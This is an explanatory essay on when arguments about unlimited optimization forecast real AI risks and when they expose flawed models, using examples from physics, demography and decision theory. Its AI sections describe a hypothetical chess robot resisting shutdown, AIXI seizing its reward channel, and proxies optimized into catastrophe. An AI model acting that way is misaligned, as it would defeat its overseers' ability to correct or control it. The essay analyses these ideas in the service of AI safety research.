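# When arguments about unlimited optimization predict the future and when they show that a model is broken

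## What does it mean to take an argument about optimization to its limit?

An optimizer is a process or agent that searches for the option scoring highest on some objective, as a chess program does when choosing moves or a firm does when adjusting prices to raise profit. Several well-known arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) start with an optimizer of unlimited power and reach extreme conclusions: infinite stakes, the loss of everything people value, or an agent that pursues total control. These are limit arguments, meaning that they derive a conclusion by letting a quantity such as computing power, time, resources or utility grow without bound. No real system is unlimited, so a reader who accepts every step still has to decide how much of the conclusion applies to anything that could exist.

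### Goals, proxies and pressure

Suppose a school district wants its children to be well educated. Nobody can measure that directly, so the district picks the teaching methods that produce the highest test scores. Education is the true goal. The test score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for that goal. It is also the district's objective, because the district uses it to choose between methods.

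Most methods have uncertain results. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, and the expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, each weighted by its probability. If a new reading scheme has a 70 percent chance of raising scores by 10 points and a 30 percent chance of lowering them by 5, and the district counts points as utility, the scheme's expected utility is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, slightly better than a scheme that is certain to raise scores by 5.

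The classical reason for modeling agents as maximizers of expected utility is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) restates in *Math for AI Safety*. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle or flip abruptly when the probabilities shift slightly, and it keeps the same preference when the same third gamble is mixed into both options. The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function. That function can rank final outcomes in any order, as *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes explicit.

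The result depends as much on how hard the district selects as on what it selects for. If the district compares five methods, the one with the best scores is probably a decent way to teach. If it compares a thousand, the winner may be a method that drills pupils on past papers. If it could search every conceivable method, the top scorer would probably be one that leaks the answers or keeps weak pupils at home on test day. The number of candidates is one measure of optimization pressure. Levine describes the same pattern in software. The makers of a content recommender want to benefit its users, but they measure benefit by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people anxious or addicted scores well because it holds their attention.

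*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents optimization pressure as a single number, k, applied to a probability distribution over states of the world. At k = 0, the optimizer leaves the distribution unchanged. As k rises, the expected score never falls, and as k goes to infinity, the probability concentrates on states whose scores are arbitrarily close to the highest attainable. One simple optimizer of this kind multiplies the starting probability of each state by $e^{k \times \text{score}}$ and rescales so that the total is 1. Taking an argument to its limit then means letting k go to infinity and finding where the probability ends up.

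Taking an argument to its limit can also show only that the model is bad. Suppose a consultant notices that pupils average 50 out of 100 on a test and gain half a point for each hour of drill, and assumes this trend continues. The predicted average is 250 out of 100 after 400 hours, and it grows forever with unlimited hours. This growth is a divergence, and here it is plainly an artefact of the consultant's simplifications. The missing constraint, the fact that would have stopped the divergence, is that the maximum score is 100.

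### Three arguments that run to an extreme

The argument from unbounded expected utility begins with a utility function that has no upper limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of an outcome worth 10<sup>15</sup> has an expected utility of a million, so it beats a certain outcome worth a thousand. However small the chance, a large enough prize makes up for it. Remote possibilities of vast value then dominate every decision, and with the right series of prizes the expected utility is infinite.

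Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the true goal once somebody optimizes for the proxy. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. In everyday cases, such as the school, the result is disappointing. Extreme optimization can lead to a much worse result, because an optimizer strong enough to find the best-scoring state of the world may find one in which the true goal is met as little as possible.

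Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals pursue the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrated it with a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to keep people from turning it off. Taken to its limit, the same reasoning implies an agent that wants control of everything, whatever its final goal.

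### Why theorists study agents that nobody could build

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay on the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that supposedly played chess. He correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

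Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, showed how a machine could play it perfectly. List every legal move, then every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. (Each line must end, because fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move make a draw.) Then work backwards from the endings to find out which first moves force a win or at least hold the draw. Shannon knew that nobody could run this. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10<sup>120</sup> lines. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need, he wrote, over 10<sup>90</sup> years for its first move. (His own figures come to about 10<sup>106</sup>, not that it matters.)

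So he went on to programs that look a few moves ahead and then score the position, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and so on. That score is a proxy that a perfect player would not need. He warned that it fails halfway through an exchange of queens, when White appears to be a queen ahead.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That was 47 years after the paper, and it took several new ideas, including a way to skip branches of the tree that cannot affect the choice of move. This history is the central example in *Unbounded analysis*, a wiki page about working out what a program would do with more computing power than physics allows. Its main claim is that if nobody can solve a problem even with infinite computing power, nobody yet understands the problem. For example, a faster machine would not have helped Poe, because he lacked the idea of a search tree.

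The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made the same case in a 2015 essay, using the example of a computer the size of Jupiter. Even with that much computing power, nobody at the time could write a program to fill the universe with diamond. The program would need a model of the world in which it could locate carbon atoms and count the bonds between them, and it would have to keep locating them after learning that atoms are made of smaller things. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) applied the idea to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Removing a constraint never makes a problem harder, since any solution to the original problem still works. Whatever stays hard with unlimited data and computing power is therefore a good candidate for the hard part of alignment.

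This claim is about understanding, and it is weaker when applied to what engineers can build. MIRI acknowledges in its own essay that researchers were advancing deep neural networks without a theory of why they worked so well.

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), does for agents in general what the full search tree did for chess. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, pointed out that unlimited computation makes optimal chess trivial but does not do the same for driving a car, because it is a challenge even to define the driving problem properly. AIXI was his proposed definition. The agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again, for m rounds. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing what it observes, and a program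 of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI drops the programs that contradict its experience. Under those that remain, it picks the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \dots a_m)=o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

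where a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the current round, and U is a universal computer that runs the program q on the agent's actions.

The formula is complete, but no computer can evaluate it. Hutter's reduced version, which competes only with agents of program length l and computation time t, needs on the order of t × 2<sup>l</sup> steps. For 1,000-bit programs, 2<sup>l</sup> is about 10<sup>301</sup>. Hutter also kept the agent's lifetime finite when setting up the theory, mainly because the limit of an infinite lifetime might not exist. For example, an agent that earns one point per round forever and an agent that earns two both have infinite totals, so we can't use the totals to tell which did better.

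According to *Unbounded analysis*, it was a great advantage that AIXI was fully specified. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could defend it by claiming to have meant something else.

### Pitfalls that the defenders list themselves

Nobody can run an unbounded program, so mistakes that a test run would expose may go unnoticed. *Unbounded analysis* presents this as the classic pitfall and describes two others that are harder to spot.

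A theorist can simplify away the hard part of a problem, and one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. Suppose the question is how an AI could come to trust a successor that it designs. If the theorist assumes that the AI can simulate its successor exactly, the AI must be larger than the successor. That assumption excludes the interesting case, in which the successor is at least as capable as the original.

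A theorist can also hide the hard part of a problem in an unspecified term. For example, AIXI's formula cannot represent an agent dropping an anvil on its own head. They could add a symbol for the expected utility of every action that alters or destroys the agent, but that wouldn't solve the problem without a rule for computing the symbol's value.

The anvil problem comes from a second idealization, the clean separation of agent and world. This idealization usually accompanies unlimited computing power, but the problem has little to do with computing power. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but is not inside the game. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept the comparison and add that a real general AI would presumably need to take account of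 being part of the universe, with physics governing its computations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises a related objection. AIXI's hypotheses cover only environments that a computer can approximate from below, and AIXI itself is not in that class, so a world containing a second AIXI matches none of the first one's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of a version called reflective AIXI, whose larger set of hypotheses includes agents like itself, but they consider its unbounded computing power a serious limitation.

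A flaw in one algorithm can also be mistaken for a flaw in intelligence in general. In a comment on johnswentworth's post, John Maxwell asked whether a failure would result from scaling up any algorithm or only from the particular infinite algorithm under discussion. The reply conceded the point. If one infinite algorithm has a problem that another avoids, the problem is not a hard one.

### Forecast, warning or missing constraint

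A valid limit argument with an extreme conclusion can be read as a forecast that real systems will get close enough to the limit for the conclusion, or something like it, to come true. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) made a similar forecast about drives that "will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design". He qualified it by defining the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

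A conditional warning is a weaker claim about what would happen if somebody pushed optimization this far, and it leaves open whether anybody will. Demski and Garrabrant mention a design check of this sort, which asks what would happen if an AI actually maximized the function it optimizes. A design that fails the check has a flaw, even if the current system is far too weak to exploit it. Cross and colleagues also draw a lesson about design, favouring systems that limit optimization pressure, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of actions instead of taking the single best.

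An extreme result may also be evidence that the model omits something. The score of 250 out of 100 is an obvious example, and Shannon offers a subtler one. He wrote that two players of unlimited intellect would look over the pieces, and then one would resign or both would agree to a draw before anyone had moved. This is mathematically correct, but it is wrong as a forecast about strong chess. Programs that beat every human still play their games out because none of them can search the whole tree. Shannon's idealized players have no such limit, and with 10<sup>120</sup> lines to check, decades of faster hardware have not brought real programs close to removing it.

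Omissions can also make a model too reassuring. MIRI's essay recounts a 2002 study in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One solution did not use the capacitors on the board. Instead, it used the circuit tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had tested their algorithm on a simulated board without radio waves, they would never have seen that solution. Kovarik (2024) lists five conditions that a model must meet before it can help evaluate a particular argument about AI risk. If Kovarik is right, a model too simple to contain a danger is no evidence against that danger.

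The same argument can support a prediction on one point and expose a flaw in the model on another. AIXI would try to take over its reward channel because controlling the channel yields more reward than earning it. Any capable reward maximizer that could reach its channel would have the same incentive, with or without infinite computing power, so this result seems to support at least a conditional warning. AIXI also has no way to represent damage to its own hardware, but that is because the model separates the agent from its environment, as a player is separate from a video game. It doesn't show that advanced AI will be careless about such damage.

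The work of Cross and colleagues divides in a similar way. They describe a railway junction with four possible settings, which people value at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the setting in which two trains collide, 0. The agent in charge agrees about the first three but values the collision at 1. Under the exponential rule given earlier, with equal starting odds, the collision has a probability of about 70 percent at k = 10 and 99.995 percent at k = 100. An agent with these values is therefore likely to cause the collision even when optimization is finite, but this doesn't show whether training would ever produce such an agent. In their informal account, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, the researchers acknowledge that their theorems show only that catastrophic proxies exist, not how likely they are. The obvious way to estimate the likelihood is to treat simpler value functions as more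 probable, but the estimate can then be arbitrarily large or small, depending on which reference computer defines "simple".

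## What have infinite results meant in other sciences?

Physicists, astronomers and demographers have all had to interpret calculations that ended in infinity or something equally extreme. Often the calculation had left out a constraint. But in 1935 Arthur Eddington, one of Britain's most respected astronomers, rejected a correct result because it seemed absurd, so the record doesn't support a rule that extreme results are always wrong or always right.

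### The radiation in a closed oven

The walls of a hot oven fill the space inside with radiation of every frequency. Classical physics gives the energy at each frequency ν in two steps. The number of different waves that fit into the oven, per unit of volume and of frequency, is 8πν²/c³, where c is the speed of light. Each wave then has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying the two gives the Rayleigh-Jeans law:

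$$u(\nu,T)=\frac{8\pi\nu^2}{c^3}\,kT$$

There is no highest frequency, so the sum over all frequencies is infinite. Even a closed box at room temperature would contain unlimited energy, nearly all of it at frequencies too high to measure. Max Planck's law keeps the count of waves and changes the average energy:

$$u(\nu,T)=\frac{8\pi\nu^2}{c^3}\,\frac{h\nu}{e^{h\nu/kT}-1}$$

Here energy at frequency ν comes only in units of hν, where h is Planck's constant. If hν is much smaller than kT, the units are too small to matter and a wave's average energy stays close to kT. If hν is much larger, a wave rarely has even one unit, and its average energy drops toward zero. The total energy is therefore finite and grows as T⁴. When hν is a tenth of kT, the classical law is about 5 percent too high. For green light at room temperature, it is too high by a factor of roughly 10<sup>36</sup>.

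Planck found his radiation law by fitting measurements, not by trying to remove this infinity, as popular accounts often suggest. Wilhelm Wien proposed a formula with a finite total in 1896, and by 1900 experimenters in Berlin had found that it failed at low frequencies. Planck adjusted Wien's formula to fit their measurements in October 1900 and derived the result, using units of energy, that December. Lord Rayleigh had published the classical form for low frequencies in June 1900, with an extra factor that suppressed the high ones. He and James Jeans settled the full classical law only in 1905. Albert Einstein pointed out that year that its total was infinite, which explained why the law could not be right. Paul Ehrenfest coined the name "ultraviolet catastrophe" in 1911.

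Jeans didn't at first think the infinity refuted the classical law. He argued that high-frequency waves gain energy so slowly that no real oven ever reaches the state the law describes. He had also proposed a missing constraint, but his was sensible and wrong, which illustrates how much harder it is to identify what a model lacks than to see that it lacks something.

In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) argues that whenever a prediction leads to division by zero, new laws or regularities will set in. He also applies this rule to forecasts of a technological singularity. His main example is the early model of the atom as a tiny solar system. In that model, an electron circling the nucleus radiates away its energy and crashes into the nucleus in far less than a second, as the attraction between them grows without bound. But physicists didn't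 need a rule about infinities to reject that prediction, because the atoms around them had not collapsed.

### A world population of infinity

Forecasts are harder, because the evidence arrives later. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

$$N(t)=\frac{1.79\times 10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}$$

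N is the number of people in year t. The denominator reaches zero late in 2026, and the paper, published in *Science*, gave the date in its title as Friday, 13 November. The fitted year had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

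The infinity comes from von Foerster and colleagues' assumption that the percentage growth rate rises with population. They reasoned that people can communicate and form coalitions against the hazards of nature, so a larger population might do better per head than a smaller one. In exponential growth, by contrast, the rate is constant and the population is finite at every date. Demographers often assume that the rate falls as crowding increases, which gives an S-shaped curve that levels off. If the rate is instead proportional to the population N, the yearly increase is proportional to N², and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

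The fit was good, with a typical error of about 7 percent over two thousand years. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so the estimate appeared to be converging. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
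| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the evident divergence from the data to the late 1970s. Both dates are defensible, depending on whether one compares population totals or growth rates. The formula requires yearly growth of 1.7 percent in 1970 and 2.1 percent in 1980. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and was down to about 1.8 percent by 1980, so it fell below the required rate during the 1970s. But the population was already above the formula's total and stayed above it until the mid-1990s. A list of follow-ups kept by Stuart Umpleby includes a 1987 article titled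 "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For nearly twenty years, the forecast looked fine to anyone who checked only the totals, even though the growth rate was already falling.

Better historical data would not have improved the prediction much. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) finds that a hyperbolic curve fits the figures from 1700 to 2000 well and reaches infinity in 2030. The date in the earlier paper's title has now passed with a little over 8 billion people alive, and the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

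Cohen's explanation is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The formula does leave this out, but the paper ends by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the average family to just over two children. The paper's subtitle also makes the forecast depend on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, concludes that von Foerster never believed the date. The authors certainly knew that their curve had a limited range. When they ran it backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, and they remarked that not even astronomers thought the universe was that old.

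The paper is best read as a warning about what would happen if growth kept following the curve, which it didn't. Anybody could have known in 1960 that the population would never be infinite. It would have been more useful to know when growth would leave the curve, but neither the infinite result nor the quality of the fit helped predict that.

### Eddington and the collapsing star

A white dwarf is what remains when a star like the sun runs out of fuel. It is about the size of the Earth, and the pressure of its tightly packed electrons holds it up against its own gravity. In 1926 Ralph Fowler applied the new quantum theory to this pressure. Under his assumptions, the pressure rises as the 5/3 power of the density, while the pressure needed to resist gravity in a star of a given mass rises only as the 4/3 power. As gravity squeezes the star, the electron pressure therefore eventually becomes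 large enough to stop the contraction, whatever the star's mass.

Fowler's formula left out relativity. In a heavy white dwarf, many electrons move at close to the speed of light, and Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, who started on the problem in 1930 during a voyage from India to England, worked out the consequences. At those speeds the pressure rises only as the 4/3 power of the density. The pressure needed to resist gravity rises at the same rate, so squeezing the star no longer helps. Above a certain mass, about 1.4 times the sun's by the modern figure, the electrons can't hold the star up at any density.

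Chandrasekhar presented his full results to the Royal Astronomical Society on 11 January 1935. Arthur Eddington, who spoke after him, said the calculation implied that the star would go on shrinking until it was a few kilometers across and its gravity was strong enough to hold in its light. He was describing what physicists began to call a black hole three decades later. Eddington regarded this as almost a reductio ad absurdum of Chandrasekhar's formula, and thought there should be "a law of Nature" to keep a star "from behaving in this absurd way".

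Eddington also objected, more specifically, that the formula combined relativistic mechanics with a non-relativistic quantum theory. That would have been a real flaw, but leading physicists who looked at the question privately sided with Chandrasekhar, and in 1942 Paul Dirac, Rudolf Peierls and Maurice Pryce published a rebuttal. Chandrasekhar shared the Nobel Prize in 1983.

Eddington inferred that the model must be missing something because its conclusion was absurd. The same inference is correct for the oven and the solar-system atom, but his case differed in two ways. First, nobody had observed a heavy star settling down where the model predicted collapse, so he was relying on his sense of what nature would allow. Second, the collapse appeared when Chandrasekhar added a constraint, the limit on an electron's speed. The more comforting result, in which heavy stars settle down, depended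 on the simplification of leaving that limit out.

Chandrasekhar's model left out some of what keeps stars from collapsing completely. Many stars that start with several times the sun's mass shed enough of it to end as white dwarfs. Others collapse only as far as a neutron star, which is far denser than a white dwarf and is supported by other forces. These facts change which stars collapse completely, but some still do. A missing constraint therefore doesn't refute an extreme result if including it only moves the threshold.

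### Black holes and the point at the center

Astronomers have since confirmed that the black holes Eddington considered absurd exist. They have tracked stars orbiting an invisible mass at the center of the Milky Way, detected gravitational waves from merging black holes, and imaged the shadow of a black hole. General relativity, which describes black holes, also implies that the collapse continues inside the hole until it reaches a singularity, where in the simplest case the density is infinite.

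*Spacetimes with Singularities* (2011) recounts that when theorists first found singularities in the equations for a collapsing star, some hoped that the cause was an artificial assumption of perfect spherical symmetry. The hope was reasonable, because particles that all fall exactly toward one point will meet there. From 1965 onwards, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved that singularities do not require this symmetry. Under very general conditions, general relativity implies that the path of some freely falling particle or light ray ends after a finite stretch and cannot continue.

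Most physicists accept that black holes exist but still don't believe in the singularity. They take the infinity at the center as a sign that general relativity fails there, because the theory omits quantum effects. Hut describes "singularity" as shorthand for an unknown inner core that a better theory will presumably show not to be singular. Observations support what the calculation implies about the outside of a black hole, but its conclusion about the center depends on conditions in which nobody has tested the theory.

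In *Where Does General Relativity Break Down?* (2022), the philosopher of physics James Weatherall argues that general relativity has no single quantity that reliably marks the high-energy regime. The best candidates are certain numbers that summarize how strongly spacetime is curved. But in some solutions, such as some plane gravitational waves, the curvature becomes large while all of these numbers stay at zero. This complicates the usual inference that a quantum theory of gravity will remove singularities because general relativity breaks down at high energies and singularities occur at high energies.

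Some singular spacetimes are flat, yet paths in them come to an end, so there is no extreme curvature for high-energy physics to correct. Weatherall allows that one could dismiss these examples as unphysical, and that realistic gravitational collapse produces unbounded curvature, but he points out that "physically reasonable" is notoriously hard to define precisely.

His other worry is that a theory can fail without producing an infinity. The equations for a rotating black hole contain a boundary called a Cauchy horizon. The theory doesn't determine what happens beyond it, even given everything that happened before it. The curvature near this boundary remains finite, so a researcher who looked only for infinities would miss the breakdown. According to the strong cosmic censorship conjecture, such horizons almost never survive small disturbances, because radiation falling toward one would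 gain energy without limit and could create a singularity. In a 2021 talk on the same subject, Weatherall noted that Mihalis Dafermos and Jonathan Luk had refuted one version of the conjecture, but he thought their work supported the version that matters physically. If that version is true, a quantum theory that removes singularities should usually remove these horizons too.

Weatherall's doubts weaken the claim that physicists can use the infinity to tell where the theory stops working, but they do not make the singularity any more believable.

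### Approaching a limit and being at it

An infinite result can also mislead because people often use "taking the limit" to mean two different things, which Norton (2012) separates in *Approximation and Idealization*. A limit property is the value that a property approaches as finite systems get larger. A limit system is an actual infinite system, whose properties need not match those limiting values.

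His example is a sphere of radius r that somebody stretches in one direction, so that it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid while its radius at the middle stays r. If the half-length is a, the volume is 4πar²/3, and for large a the surface area is close to π²ar. The ratio of surface to volume therefore approaches

$$\frac{\pi^2 a r}{4\pi a r^2/3}=\frac{3\pi}{4r}\approx\frac{2.36}{r}$$

In the infinite limit, the ellipsoids become a cylinder of radius r. A cylinder of length L has a side surface of 2πrL and a volume of πr²L, so its ratio of surface to volume is 2/r. The ellipsoids' ratios never get near 2/r. An ellipsoid ten times as long as it is wide has a ratio of about 2.37/r, and stretching it further brings the ratio closer to 2.36/r.

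The reason is that a very long ellipsoid, though almost indistinguishable from a cylinder around its middle, narrows toward both ends, and the narrowing takes up the same proportion of its length however long it is. The infinite cylinder has no ends, so it has no taper. Somebody who used it to study very long ellipsoids would be wrong by 15 percent, and making the ellipsoids longer would not reduce the error.

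The limit property and the limit system sometimes agree. If the sphere grows into a capsule, a cylinder with round caps, the caps matter less and less as it lengthens. The ratio approaches 2/r, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. In other cases there is no limit system. A sphere that expands in every direction has a ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero, but an infinite sphere is impossible because all of its points would have to be infinitely far from its center.

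The mismatch can be much worse than 15 percent. Norton describes a row of masses joined by springs, a simple model of a crystal. Any finite row at rest stays at rest until something disturbs it, and its energy is constant. An infinite row can start moving by itself, with a disturbance that comes in "from infinity", which violates the conservation of energy. Mathematical physicists add conditions that exclude these motions rather than conclude that long crystals could start moving by themselves. Norton describes this as the finite systems controlling the infinite ones, because the infinite system has to change when the two conflict.

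*Infinite Idealizations* (Norton, 2012) gives a case from thermodynamics in which the limiting values are useful although no process could have them all. Heat flows from a hot body to a slightly cooler one. If the temperature difference is made smaller and the time correspondingly longer, so that 100 units of heat always pass, the entropy created, a measure of waste, falls toward zero. In the limit, the temperature difference and the entropy created are both zero, and the heat passed is still 100. No heat flows between bodies at the same temperature, even in infinite time, so no infinite process has all three values, but they describe very slow finite processes extremely well.

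Any argument about an optimizer of unlimited power can likewise be about either what finite optimizers approach as they get stronger or an optimizer that is literally unlimited.

### When the idealization is removed

In 2004 the philosopher John Earman proposed that an effect in an idealized model is not a genuine physical effect if it disappears when the idealizations are removed. *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) quotes this principle with approval. By this principle, the spontaneous motion of the infinite row of springs is not a genuine physical effect, because no finite row has it. Chandrasekhar's collapse passes the test because it appeared when he made the model more realistic.

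Boiling water seems to be a counterexample to Earman's principle. In statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of particles, a phase transition such as boiling is a point at which some quantity jumps or changes abruptly. For a finite number of particles, the functions involved are always smooth, so the theory yields a true jump only when the number of particles is infinite. In *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues quote the physicist Leo Kadanoff's conclusion that phase transitions require an infinite system. Water in a kettle boils even though it has a finite number of molecules, but on a strict reading of Earman's principle, boiling would not be a genuine effect.

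Some philosophers, including Robert Batterman, hold that the infinite idealization is indispensable to the explanation, so a principle that rejects anything that depends on it must be too strict. Others, including Norton and Jeremy Butterfield, reply that the explanation needs only the limit property of finite kettles, not an infinite kettle.

Norton illustrates the reply with the function (x/L)<sup>2n</sup>, which is smooth for any finite n. At x = 0.99L, its value is about 0.82 when n is 10 and about two billionths when n is 1,000. At x = 1.01L, the values are 1.2 and more than 400 million. As n grows, the curve looks more and more like a flat floor between two vertical walls, though it never becomes vertical. With n around 10<sup>23</sup>, which is closer to the number of molecules in a kettle, no instrument could distinguish the curve from one with truly vertical walls. Real boiling is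 also an extremely rapid change that the mathematics of the limit describes as a jump. Norton adds that if an experiment did find a true jump, it would refute the theory that matter consists of finitely many atoms.

This reply seems right, and it makes Earman's principle more precise. Without the idealization, boiling still happens but is no longer perfectly sharp. An extreme result can therefore be false as stated and still describe large finite systems very well, provided that finite systems get steadily closer to it as they grow and that real ones are large enough. Luo and Chua think that work of this kind has largely answered Batterman's worry.

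They also make the test less demanding. Nobody has a complete description of the world to compare a model with, so physicists can't remove every idealization at once and instead remove them one at a time. For example, Niels Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. When Arnold Sommerfeld added it, most of Bohr's results survived, with small corrections that matched fine details of the light from hydrogen. Sommerfeld's version still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but it showed that Bohr's success did not depend on leaving out relativity.

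Physicists have only partly tested whether the singularity in a black hole results from simplifications in the model. Penrose and Hawking showed that it still appears without the assumption of spherical symmetry. Nobody knows whether it would still appear if quantum effects were included, because there is no established theory of quantum gravity.

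## Does expected utility break down when utility has no upper bound?

Norton found a mismatch in stretched spheres between approaching a limit and being at it. A similar mismatch arises in decision theory from a gambling problem about three hundred years old.

### A ticket with no fair price

In the St. Petersburg game, somebody flips a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, ask what the ticket is worth to Lin, an imaginary buyer who values every extra dollar equally, however many she already has. Lin starts with a shortened game that pays nothing if the first n flips are all tails. Its expected value in dollars is

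$$\frac12\cdot 2+\frac14\cdot 4+\dots+\frac1{2^n}\cdot 2^n=1+1+\dots+1=n$$

The full game never pays less than the shortened one and sometimes pays more, so it is worth more than n dollars. This holds for every n, which is why people say the game has infinite expected value.

The ticket still has no exact price, though. It always pays a finite sum, so if Lin already has something worth more to her than any finite sum (Russell and Isaacs suggest true love), she would be foolish to swap it for the ticket. The ticket is therefore worth more than every finite amount but less than anything else worth more than every finite amount. Nothing lies between the two, so whatever Lin gives up for the ticket is worth either less or more than the ticket.

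With money, the obvious missing constraint is the casino's limited wealth. A casino that owns 2<sup>30</sup> dollars, about a billion, can't pay the larger prizes. If it pays out everything it has when a long run of tails makes the prize larger than that, the ticket's expected value is $31.

Daniel Bernoulli answered differently in 1738, proposing that a dollar matters less to somebody who already has many. If utility grows as the logarithm of money, a buyer with no other wealth should pay just $4. But the seller can raise the prizes to $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the square of the last. Their utilities then double at each step, and the expected utility is infinite again. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace this observation back at least to Karl Menger in 1934. The same method works against any utility function without an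 upper limit, because a large enough prize always has the utility the seller needs.

### How the principles contradict one another

So far the result is strange but consistent. The argument for a contradiction starts with a list of prizes A<sub>0</sub>, A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub> and so on, where A<sub>0</sub> is nothing and each later prize is more than twice as good as the one before, meaning that a coin flip between nothing and the next prize is always better than having the current prize for sure. Any utility function with no upper limit allows such a list. The argument also assumes that replacing every part of a lottery with something better makes the lottery better, and that no lottery is better than itself.

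Consider the lottery

$$L=\tfrac12A_0+\tfrac14A_1+\tfrac18A_2+\tfrac1{16}A_3+\dots$$

where the fractions are probabilities. Replace A<sub>0</sub> with a coin flip between nothing and A<sub>1</sub>, replace A<sub>1</sub> with a coin flip between nothing and A<sub>2</sub>, and continue in the same way down the list. Each replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery must be better than L.

In the new lottery, the chance of A<sub>1</sub> is half of 1/2, which is 1/4. The chance of A<sub>2</sub> is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and so on. The chance of nothing is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which adds up to 1/2. These are the probabilities of L. We have improved every part of L and ended up with L again, so L is better than L.

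A finite list of prizes doesn't cause this problem. If A<sub>3</sub> were the last prize in the lottery, replacing it would introduce A<sub>4</sub>, and the new lottery really would be better.

One possible reply is that all infinitely good lotteries are equally good, so improving one need not make it better. This fails once outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose a lottery gives +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. We can group the outcomes in pairs, +1 with −3, +9 with −27, and so on. Within each pair the first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so the first pair averages −1/3, the second averages −3, and later pairs are worse still. The whole lottery should therefore be no better than a guaranteed loss of 1/3.

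But we could equally leave +1 alone and pair −3 with +9, then −27 with +81. These pairs have averages of +1 and +9, and later pairs have higher averages. Every part of the lottery is now at least as good as a certain gain of 1, so the whole lottery should be too, which contradicts the conclusion from the previous pairing. Both conclusions rely on the principle that if every part of a lottery is at least as good as some fixed outcome, so is the whole lottery, and the same for "no better than". This principle is weaker than the one in the first proof.

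### Two routes to the same clash

Russell and Isaacs derive a contradiction of the same kind from what they call Countable Independence, which extends von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom about mixing gambles from finite lists of gambles to infinite ones. A defender of unbounded utility could reject the extension. Russell and Isaacs reply with a story about what happens to Lin if she rejects it.

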